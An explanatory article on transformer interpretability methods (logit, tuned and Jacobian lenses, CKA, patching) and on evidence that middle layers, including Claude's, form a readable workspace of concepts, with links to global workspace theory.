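# Do transformer models have a readable middle-layer workspace for audio and images as well as text?

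## Transformer layers, readout methods and global workspace theory

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a band of middle layers in the company's Claude language models holds a small, changing set of concepts that an observer can read out as words. Many of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Claude depends on these concepts for some kinds of silent reasoning, such as working out an intermediate fact before replying. The researchers likened the set to the "global workspace", a shared channel in the brain that some neuroscientists regard as the basis of conscious access. Their evidence comes mostly from text, but models of the same general design also take in speech and images, and some produce no words. The band could be a general feature of such models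 or a by-product of training on language.

### How a transformer processes text

Claude, like almost every other large language model, is a transformer, a neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary sizes range from about 50,000 tokens in the early model GPT-2 to more than 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM. Given a stretch of text, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

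At each token position the network keeps a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. At the input this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. A block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that if h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what that layer computes,

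h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing of its own. Information that one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it.

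After the last layer, the network rescales the vector to a standard size (normalisation, or "norm" below) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Models have different numbers of layers, so it helps to give a layer's position as a percentage, from 0 at the input to 100 at the output. Gurnee and colleagues do this for Claude, sampling 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbering them on that scale.

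### Three ways to read a middle layer as words

Only the last layer has to produce something that the unembedding can turn into words. But since every layer adds to the same running vector, one can ask what the model would output if all the remaining layers added nothing. That is the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens dates from 2020 and GPT-2, where the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer from layer to layer. It works poorly on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that in BLOOM and in Meta's small OPT model, the top-ranked token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that the logit lens systematically favours some words over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers;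 by the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. One cause is that layers not only add information but also change what directions in the vector represent, so a decoder made for the last layer misreads the earlier ones.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a translator, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

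tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

They train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's output and the model's final output. The trained lens predicts the model's next token much better than the logit lens does. But matching the final output is the wrong target for finding intermediate steps. On a prompt where "Mars" is the intermediate step to the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from a depth of 38 per cent onward, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

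The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained translator with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here each entry records how much one coordinate of the final residual stream moves when one coordinate of the middle-layer vector moves slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute this table by backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, and then average it:

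J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

The average runs over positions t in the text, over all positions t′ at or after t, and over about 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, from text resembling the model's training data. Including later positions matters, because it credits a direction for words that the model may produce some way further on as well as for the very next one. Reading a layer then takes one extra multiplication:

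lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this readout is the same as the logit lens. In the last few layers, J_ℓ is close to the identity, so the two readouts agree.

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream and no normalisation shows what the extra matrix does. Suppose the model is answering a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first coordinate and the score for "eight" from the second. At some middle layer the vector is h = (0.2, 2), and the later layers do nothing except exchange the two coordinates. The logit lens applies the unembedding to h directly. It gives "spider" a score of 0.2 and "eight" a score of 2, so it reads "eight". The J-lens first multiplies by the Jacobian of the later layers, which in this case is simply the exchange:

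J = [0 1; 1 0], so J h = (2, 0.2)

Now "spider" scores 2 and "eight" scores 0.2, which softmax converts to roughly 86 and 14 per cent. The large number in the second slot already represented "spider", but the final decoder does not read "spider" from that slot.

The later layers of a real model have effects that vary with the prompt, unlike the toy model's fixed exchange of coordinates. A Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with that prompt's particular use of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency, so averaging over prompts does more than reduce noise. If the toy model's later layers exchanged the coordinates in half of all contexts and left them alone in the other half, every entry of J would be 0.5, both words would score 1.1, and the lens would favour neither. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026)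 derive the general version in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*: averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and similar across contexts. This preference matters for the dispute over whether the lens itself produces the bands.

As few as ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses at finding known intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more prompts brought modest gains. The default lens for that model stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. The J-lens is the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the directions that best predict an answer are not necessarily the ones that produce it.

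The difference also appears in small public models. Louapre (2026), in *J-Space*, gave Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4b the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers shown gave weak completions such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29, about 85 per cent of the way through the model. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21, a little past 60 per cent of the way through. The spider concept ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This is only one prompt, and the reader knows in advance which word to look for, but it illustrates the main practical claim for the J-lens, that it recovers the intermediate concept several layers earlier than the logit lens.

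### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by the averaged Jacobian gives a matrix, W_U J_ℓ, with one row per vocabulary token. Each row, called a J-lens vector, is the direction at layer ℓ that most raises that token's score on average over contexts. In the toy model, the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "eight" are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the reverse of what the unembedding alone would give. Ignoring normalisation, the lens score for a word is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation, so a researcher can track one concept's score without ranking the whole vocabulary.

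There are far more tokens than coordinates in the residual stream. J-lens vectors therefore overlap, and taken all together they can reproduce any activation whatever in many different ways, which would make a statement like "this activation consists of J-lens vectors" empty. Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions to give it content. An activation belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of only a few J-lens vectors, and if every one of them enters with a weight of zero or more:

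h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

They usually cap k at 25, roughly the number of J-lens vectors they found active at once in Claude's middle layers, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The J-space is a large collection of cones, one for each possible choice of k tokens, rather than a vector space. Two activations that each use 25 vectors can add up to one that needs 50, which lies outside the J-space.

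Most real activations also lie outside the J-space. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point that satisfies both restrictions, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Gurnee and colleagues approximate the nearest point with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds a short list of vectors that together reconstruct the activation. This list is usually less repetitive than the 25 top-scoring words, because near-synonyms and spelling variants point in similar directions and tend to score high together.

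The J-lens's most obvious limit is that a concept without a single-token name has no vector of its own, because the unembedding has one row per token and the lens therefore has one vector per token. When Claude reads a scenario that invites blackmail, the J-lens gives the fragment "black". For photosynthesis it gives at best "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that a human reader has to put together. Extending the derivation to longer words is awkward because the chance of producing the second fragment depends on having already produced the first. Gurnee and colleagues offer a workaround, the template lens, which averages the activations found just before a given word would appear in specially written passages. They did this for about 12,700 words, and it did much better than the J-lens on words of several tokens, but it still needs a word list. A timbre, a texture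 or the position of an object in a picture may have no short name, so an empty readout in an audio or image model is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

A readout is also a flat list. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear in it without any sign of how they relate.

### Methods for changing and comparing activations

A word that appears in a readout might be a by-product that nothing later in the network uses. Finding out takes an intervention.

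Ablation means removing part of a model's computation, such as a whole layer, a set of attention heads or a single direction in the residual stream, and observing what the model can no longer do. Removing the "spider" direction from the toy activation leaves (0.2, 0), and after the later layers swap the coordinates, only "eight" has a nonzero score. Removal can also put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which lowers performance for reasons unrelated to the concept. Careful experiments therefore compare the damage with that from removing random directions or randomly chosen components.

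In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and position. If the second run then gives the first prompt's answer, the copied activations carried the information that changed the answer. Repeating this at each layer shows where the relevant information is present and still in use. The method doesn't require mapping activations to vocabulary tokens. But it copies everything in the vector at once, so it is better at showing where information is than what it is.

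A lens-coordinate swap is narrower. It measures how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the amounts are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse (needed because the two vectors are seldom at right angles), and the new activation is

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. In the toy model the amounts are 2 of "spider" and 0.2 of "eight". The swap turns (0.2, 2) into (2, 0.2), and the later layers turn that into an output of "eight". A third coordinate, had there been one, would have kept its value. In the experiments on Claude the exchange is usually between two concepts of the same kind, such as two animals or two countries, and the test is whether the final answer changes to match.

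Centred kernel alignment (CKA) changes nothing in the model. It compares two layers by asking whether they arrange the same set of items in the same way. For each layer one computes a table of how similar every item is to every other and centres the table by subtracting row and column averages. The score is then the match between the two tables K and L:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The calculation uses only similarities between items, so the toy model's exchange of coordinates would not lower the score, and the two layers can even belong to different models with vectors of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues use J-lens vectors as the items. Others use the activations for a set of sentences or pictures, so CKA also works where there are no words to read.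 Runs of neighbouring layers with high mutual scores appear as blocks, and in Claude such blocks suggested dividing the layers into early, middle and late bands. A high score is evidence that two layers arrange the items similarly, but not of what that arrangement is for.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. This suits routine work but makes it hard for one processor to use information that another has extracted. According to the theory, the brain solves this by selecting one piece of information at a time and broadcasting it to all the processors, any of which can then act on it. The broadcast information becomes conscious, and a person can usually report it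 because the receiving processors include those that produce speech.

In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) based a neural framework for global workspace theory on three observations: much processing happens without consciousness, consciousness requires attention, and some tasks require consciousness, such as holding information for a long time and combining operations in new ways. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, they attributed the broadcast to neurons with long-range connections, spread through the brain but denser in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the parts of the temporal cortex that handle later, more abstract stages of processing.

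In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the Anthropic work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give two experimental signatures of entry into the workspace. The first is ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person consciously perceives, activity jumps to a strong, sustained state across much of the brain, whereas a stimulus too weak to notice produces only a brief, local wave of activity. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes produces one response and sometimes the other, but rarely an intermediate one. The second signature is limited capacity. Contents compete for entry, and attending to one can shut another out, as when people busy with a visual task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. In other cases, the first task delays the second by hundreds of milliseconds.

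Transformers have no obvious counterpart to some parts of global workspace theory. Their layers run once from bottom to top for each token, with no feedback loops inside that pass, so Gurnee and colleagues claim a match to the theory's functional properties more firmly than to its architecture.

"Conscious" can mean two things here. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. It is a functional notion that experiments can test for. Phenomenal consciousness means subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or be in pain. How the two relate has long been disputed. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace, so a machine with the right functional organisation could in principle be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel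 argues in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) that the theory does not settle the question for machines. The experiments on layers bear only on access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

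### What the Anthropic experiments test

From the literature on conscious access Gurnee and colleagues took five functional properties and turned each into something one can check in a language model:

- Report: asked what it has in mind, the model names what is in its J-space.
- Directed control: an instruction to concentrate on something brings it into the J-space, even while the model is writing about something else.
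- Internal reasoning: the unspoken middle steps of a problem appear there, and changing them changes the answer.
- Flexible reuse: one representation, such as that of a country, serves many different operations, for instance finding its capital, its language or its continent.
- Selectivity: routine work, such as continuing a passage in fluent Spanish, goes on without the J-space.

The first of these is partly built into the method, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The case for a workspace therefore rests mainly on the other four, which are not built in, and also on where in the network they hold. A workspace in the theory's sense should come after some initial processing and before a particular output is prepared, which in a transformer means somewhere in the middle.

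The evidence needs to establish both whether transformers have such a band at all and whether it appears when the input or output is something other than text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons why Claude's J-space might consist of words. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for the intermediate steps. The second is that words may dominate because they also make up most of the input. The first explanation implies that a model that takes speech as input and answers in text should still have a middle band readable as words. Gurnee and colleagues also predict that a language model able to generate images could develop a visual part to its workspace. A model that outputs only movements or measurements, with no vocabulary, has no unembedding into words, so the J-lens cannot produce a readout in words. Any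 evidence for a middle band in such a model has to come from CKA, ablation and patching.

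## Evidence from 2024 and 2025 that middle layers hold shared concepts

In 2024 and 2025, before the J-lens, several research groups concluded that a transformer's middle layers work with meanings more than with particular words. They used the logit lens, similarity scores, trained classifiers and layer deletion, mostly on small open models.

### Llama-2's detour through English

About 90 per cent of the text that Meta used to train its Llama-2 models was English and only 0.13 per cent was Chinese, yet the models can work in both. A popular explanation was that such a model translates a foreign prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with prompts that have only one sensible next word.

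One kind of prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. Another is a cloze test, in which the model supplies a missing word from its description, such as something used to play soccer and basketball. The Chinese answers came from 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so the logit lens gives a probability for "花" and for "flower" at every layer. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it would have hidden any intermediate step in English.

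In the first half of the layers, neither version of the word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's slowly gained on it, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. Prompts in German, French and Russian gave the same pattern. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and when repeating Chinese words, the probabilities of the two versions rose together.

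Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of the middle-layer vector has anything to do with output words. Their "token energy" compares the vector's alignment with the rows of the unembedding, u_t, to the alignment of those rows with one another:

E(h) = √( mean cos²(h, u_t) / mean cos²(u_s, u_t) )

A value of 100 per cent would mean that the vector lies as close to the vocabulary as a typical token does. In Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, the translation prompts went through three phases. (A uniform guess over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits.)

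| Depth | Entropy of the logit-lens reading | Token energy | More probable version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–50% | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 50–88% | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 88–100% | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy stays flat for another 30 layers after the English reading rises, and increases only when Chinese takes over. If the model had converted its input to the English token "flower" and started again from there, token energy should have risen with the English reading. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers represent a concept, and that the English word is the nearest token to it because English dominated the training data. In their account, English is a semantic pivot. This fits the data, but most of the vector remains unidentified, and they say they understand little of its structure. The logit lens starts to give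 sensible words at the 50 per cent mark, but the concept may form earlier, since in Gemma the J-lens found "spider" several layers before the logit lens did.

### The semantic hub

If training data alone explains why the readings are in English, a model trained mostly on Chinese should give Chinese readings. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. When Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, processes English text, its middle-layer representations are closer to Chinese tokens and become closer to English ones only near the end. The English-dominated Llama-3 does the opposite with Chinese text. On 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token from layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, so the effect isn't limited to word lists. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio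 LLM?*, later found many Chinese readings in Qwen3-Omni when it processed English audio.

Wu and colleagues also tested for shared representations without going through the vocabulary. They took the residual stream at the last token of an English sentence x, of its Chinese translation y and of an unrelated Chinese sentence u, and checked at each layer whether

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

where sim is cosine similarity. The comparison with u is necessary because raw cosines between high-dimensional vectors are hard to interpret. Over 5,260 sentence pairs the translations were closer than the unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

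This also held for BLOOM, whose training languages are more evenly balanced. But the logit lens showed no dominant language in BLOOM's middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. A model can apparently have shared representations in its middle layers that the logit lens can't decode. This limitation matters for any model in which words are a small part of the training data.

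The same similarity test, or a logit-lens version of it, worked on inputs further from ordinary language:

- Arithmetic: "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to English expressions with a different value, even though the two share no numbers.
- Code: after a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" over the token that actually came next. "Or" and "not" scored lower. Just before a function argument they were closer to the argument's name, such as "start", than to the value the program went on to use.
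- Sentence structure: a sentence was closer to a formal notation of its own meaning than to the same notation with two people's names exchanged, which rules out an explanation by shared words. BLOOM did little better than chance on this one.
- Images: in LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that turn image patches into tokens, 1,000 photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions.
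- Sound: in SALMONN, an audio-text model, 1,000 ten-second clips were closer to labels such as "duck quacking" when the label matched.

The evidence for images and sound is weaker than the rest. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures and found the token nearest to each patch's internal representation. At the best layers, this token was the right colour word a little more than 20 per cent of the time. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but low for such simple images.

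Wu and colleagues tested whether the models use this shared space by using English words to change their activations while they processed something else. In the most informative test, they gave Llama "4=1+", which it normally continues with "3". They computed the difference between middle-layer activations for "two" and "three" in English sentences, scaled it, and added it at the plus sign. If this only made the token "2" more likely, the model would write "4=1+2", which is false. Instead, it wrote "4=1+2+1". At the best strength, it completed more than 90 per cent of the 846 sums correctly in this way, which shows that the added concept affected the rest of the calculation as well as the next token.

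Steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as steering with words in the text's own language. In code, steering with "start" minus "end" led Llama-2 to call Python's range function with two arguments in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases where it would otherwise have used one.

In an image test, experimenters gave Chameleon a picture containing two colours. They replaced the activations for one colour with a vector built from the English names of that colour and a new one, then asked which colours the picture contained. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, so making the new word more likely in general wouldn't have been enough. At the best layer, the swap succeeded in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases. In an audio test, they played animal sounds to SALMONN, added the difference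 between the vectors for two animals' names at layer 13, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. The probability of "yes" moved in the expected direction. Neither animal's name was a possible answer, so the model had to connect the name with a fact about the animal.

These are good controls against the simplest objection, that the English word just leaks into the output. But the percentages are the highest values across several strengths or layers. They also show only that adding an English direction is enough to change how the model handles a picture or a sound. A strong enough addition might make the model process the input in a way it rarely does on its own.

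### Deleting and swapping layers

Layer deletion does not require a vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy on the most likely next token. Middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, as was swapping the last two layers in some models. Wes Gurnee, one of the paper's four authors, was later first author of the Anthropic paper, so the two lines of work are not fully independent.

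CKA scores between layers formed blocks in these models, much as they later did in Claude. From this and several other measurements Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

- Detokenisation: attention heads in the first layers look mostly at nearby tokens and combine word fragments into words and names.
- Feature engineering: the next layers work out what words mean in context. A linear classifier that judged whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences did best on middle-layer activations.
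- Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and logit-lens readings become more certain.
- Residual sharpening: in the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

The word-meaning result is weak. In the five models that Lad and colleagues compared, the classifier's accuracy peaked below 65 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50. The comparison between the two methods is more useful, because a classifier can detect word meanings before the logit lens gives a confident reading. The logit lens therefore misses information that is already there. Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis and add that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

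The layers with the shared concepts are also the ones a model can most easily do without. Deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream. The middle layers' robustness to deletion is evidence that their work is spread over many layers, but it has little bearing on whether the model needs any particular concept.

### How useful each layer is

Engineers often use the output of a language model's last layer as a numerical summary of a text, for sorting documents or ranking search results. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 such tasks, using Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The last layer appears to be too specialised for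 the training task.

They also measured how spread out the vectors for a prompt's tokens are. One takes the table of dot products between these vectors, finds its eigenvalues, divides each by their sum to get shares p_i, and computes the entropy

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy S is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and log n if they use n directions equally. In Pythia, the entropy drops markedly at mid-depth, and it drops more in larger versions of the model. The drop also deepens during training, while the earliest layers settle quickly.

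Skean and colleagues attribute this compression to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it. They cite AIM, an image model trained this way, which has the same dip and performs best in its middle layers, while four other vision models improve all the way to the last layer. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, and its curve is fairly flat. BERT isn't trained that way and shows no strong dip, yet some of its earlier layers outperform its last. Compression and usefulness may be separate properties that coincide in some models.

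The match between languages in multilingual models can peak after the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison in which the match grew until about three-quarters of the way through the model and then declined.

### Repeating layers

The most striking and least settled part of this evidence comes from layer-duplication experiments described on a blog. In mid-2024 David Noel Ng made a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B run seven of its middle layers twice, without changing the weights. The resulting model, *RYS XLarge*, took first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. Its model card lists an average gain of 2.61 per cent. The score rose by 17.72 per cent on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but fell by 2.05 per cent on following instructions.

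In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) repeated the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, using 16 arithmetic questions and 16 scenarios about people's emotions, then retested 397 candidates on larger sets. The candidates with the best trade-offs between size and score all repeated a single block within layers 26 to 33, at 40 to 52 per cent depth. Repeating only layer 33 raised the emotion score by 0.09 and the arithmetic score by 0.02. Ng chose the best candidates using the same questions that produced these scores, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

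Ng links the result to a shared space, arguing that a layer can run twice without disrupting the next one if its input and output are in the same format. To support this, Ng compared English and Chinese versions of one factual sentence and one line of poetry. Averaged over the layers, similarity was 0.92 for the same content in different languages and 0.88 for different content in the same language. Subtracting the average of the four vectors made the gap much wider, and the scores for different content in the same language became negative. The subtraction itself partly causes this, because four vectors that sum to zero cannot all point in similar directions. Ng also used only four texts, while Wu and colleagues used 5,260 pairs.

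Other duplication experiments found benefits from repeating different layers. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, repeated only the attention part of layers and often got a significant improvement from repeating the initial ones. Lad and colleagues saw benchmark gains from repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent depth. The procedures and models differ, so these results don't directly contradict Ng's, but they show that a benefit from repetition doesn't reliably identify a middle band.

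### Shared concepts and a workspace

All this work uses "the middle" loosely. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that different studies of layers analyse a classifier's target, the similarity of two layers, a coarse block or a geometric quantity. Studies can therefore agree that something happens mid-depth without agreeing on one band of layers with definite edges.

A workspace also has to be small, but a similarity score between whole vectors doesn't measure size. Translations could have similar vectors whether a few directions carry their common meaning or thousands do. The low token energy in Llama-2 suggests that little of the vector is readable as words, but Wendler and colleagues did not count how many concepts the vector holds at once.

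Most of the words that Wendler and Wu found were the answer in another language, such as "flower" before the model outputs "花". The readings therefore also fall short of showing silent reasoning, which would require words for steps that the answer leaves out, such as "spider" before the model outputs "eight". Claude's English intermediate step in a Chinese antonym task comes closer to this.

The interventions by Wu and colleagues are the best evidence from this period that models use shared concepts, but these interventions add a concept rather than remove one. Showing that a model depends on its shared concepts would require ablating only those concepts, which means separating them from the rest of the activation. Neither whole-vector similarity nor layer deletion provides a way to do this.

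## How Claude's layers divide into early, middle and late bands

The J-lens can make that separation because it gives every vocabulary token its own direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to examine which of Claude's layers hold nameable concepts, how many they hold at once and how strongly the rest of the network responds to them. Most of their figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

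### Three blocks of layers

The simplest comparison uses only the J-lens vectors, without activations from any particular text. Gurnee and colleagues used CKA to score how similarly two layers arrange these vectors. For example, the layers at 50 and 60 per cent depth get a high score if the vector for "Paris" is close to the one for "London" and far from the one for "spoon" in both layers, and the rest of the vocabulary is equally consistent.

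Scoring every pair of layers produces a square grid. In Sonnet 4.5, the high scores form an early block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short late one.

Gurnee and colleagues infer what each block of layers does from the first and last layers, because the division into blocks alone doesn't reveal it. At the first layer, the residual stream contains only the current token, so the J-lens vectors there can't mean much. At the last layer, the vectors must represent the next-token prediction. If the layers within a block work alike, content that belongs to neither the input nor the output has to be in the middle block.

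The edges of the bands look sharper than they are because the 25 sampled layers are about 4 percentage points apart, so a gradual change between two of them shows up as a single step. Gurnee and colleagues add that some models have a more gradual transition, or smaller blocks inside the large ones. The late band is very short, with only two sampled layers, at 96 and 100 per cent, if the middle band ends at 92 per cent.

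### What changes at 38 and 92 per cent

Four further statistics place the boundaries at about 38 and 92 per cent of depth. One is next-token accuracy, which measures how close a layer's readout is to the output. It is the share of positions at which one of the lens's top-ranked words is also the model's top prediction for the next token.

Another is excess kurtosis. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score s, and excess kurtosis measures how far a few of these scores stand out from the rest:

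excess kurtosis = mean((s − s̄)⁴) / (mean((s − s̄)²))² − 3

Scores that follow a bell curve, as random noise might, have an excess kurtosis of 0. If just 25 out of 100,000 tokens with such scores moved to 15 standard deviations above the mean, the excess kurtosis would rise to about 11. A high value therefore means that the lens gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest.

Persistence is how often the top word in the readout is still on top some positions later. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the rate after shuffling the positions, since common words sometimes recur by chance. The topic of a passage should persist from token to token, while a prediction of the next token should change almost every time.

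The last statistic, effective dimension, is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to account for a given share of the variation among the J-lens vectors. If it is small, the vectors for thousands of different words lie in a few shared directions, and the lens distinguishes those words poorly.

| Statistic | Early band (to about 38%) | Middle band | Late band (from about 92%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
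| Next-token accuracy | near zero | steps up, then rises slowly | jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | rises | falls |
| Persistence of the top word | near chance | rises sharply and peaks | falls back toward chance |
| Effective dimension | small | rises sharply at the start | rises again, but less |

The start of the middle band is the better-supported boundary because all four statistics rise there. Kurtosis and persistence are the most informative. Together they show that the lens begins to pick out particular words and that these words remain top-ranked across successive tokens. In the late band, accuracy jumps and persistence falls, as expected if the readout had become a prediction of the next token.

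Gurnee and colleagues call their judgement about the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". They chose the boundary by looking at the curves, without first defining what distinguishes a workspace representation from one that prepares the output. The distinction is also unclear in practice, because next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle band.

Comparing the J-lens with the two older lenses gives similar boundaries and also divides the middle band in two. Up to 33 per cent depth, the three lenses almost never agree on the top word. From 38 to 58 per cent, the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit lens vectors rises rapidly from near zero to about 0.7. The readouts still differ in this range, which is where the J-lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens misses. From 62 to 92 per cent, the logit lens starts to show these concepts too. After that, all three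 lenses converge on the next token.

Anthropic published invited responses to the work from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One respondent, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but is not convinced of every detail in the structural half of the original paper. Nanda thinks some of the evidence might have other explanations or might not carry over to other models.

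### Ambiguous inputs

The CKA blocks and the four statistics all depend on the J-lens, so a lens that fails in early layers could produce the same results. The lens's vectors in those layers lie in only a few directions, and its readouts would be uninformative whether or not the layers contained concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements can't distinguish a layer without concepts from one the lens can't read.

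The tuned lens provides limited evidence about the early layers. Its translators there are nearly the identity matrix plus a constant vector, and its whole advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant, which is the same for every text. So although the tuned lens could learn any linear map, it extracted almost nothing more from the early activations than the logit lens did. But it was trained to match the final output, which would not necessarily make it detect intermediate concepts.

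A better check is to look for a change at the same depth without using any lens. Gurnee and colleagues did this by giving the model inputs that were halfway between two words. Each token normally enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding. The experimenters replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, raised α from 0 to 1, and recorded the residual stream at the position of the mixed token at every layer.

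Their first measurement does not involve the J-lens. For each sentence and layer, they took the activations for pure B and pure A and calculated how far along the line between them the activation for the mixture lay:

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

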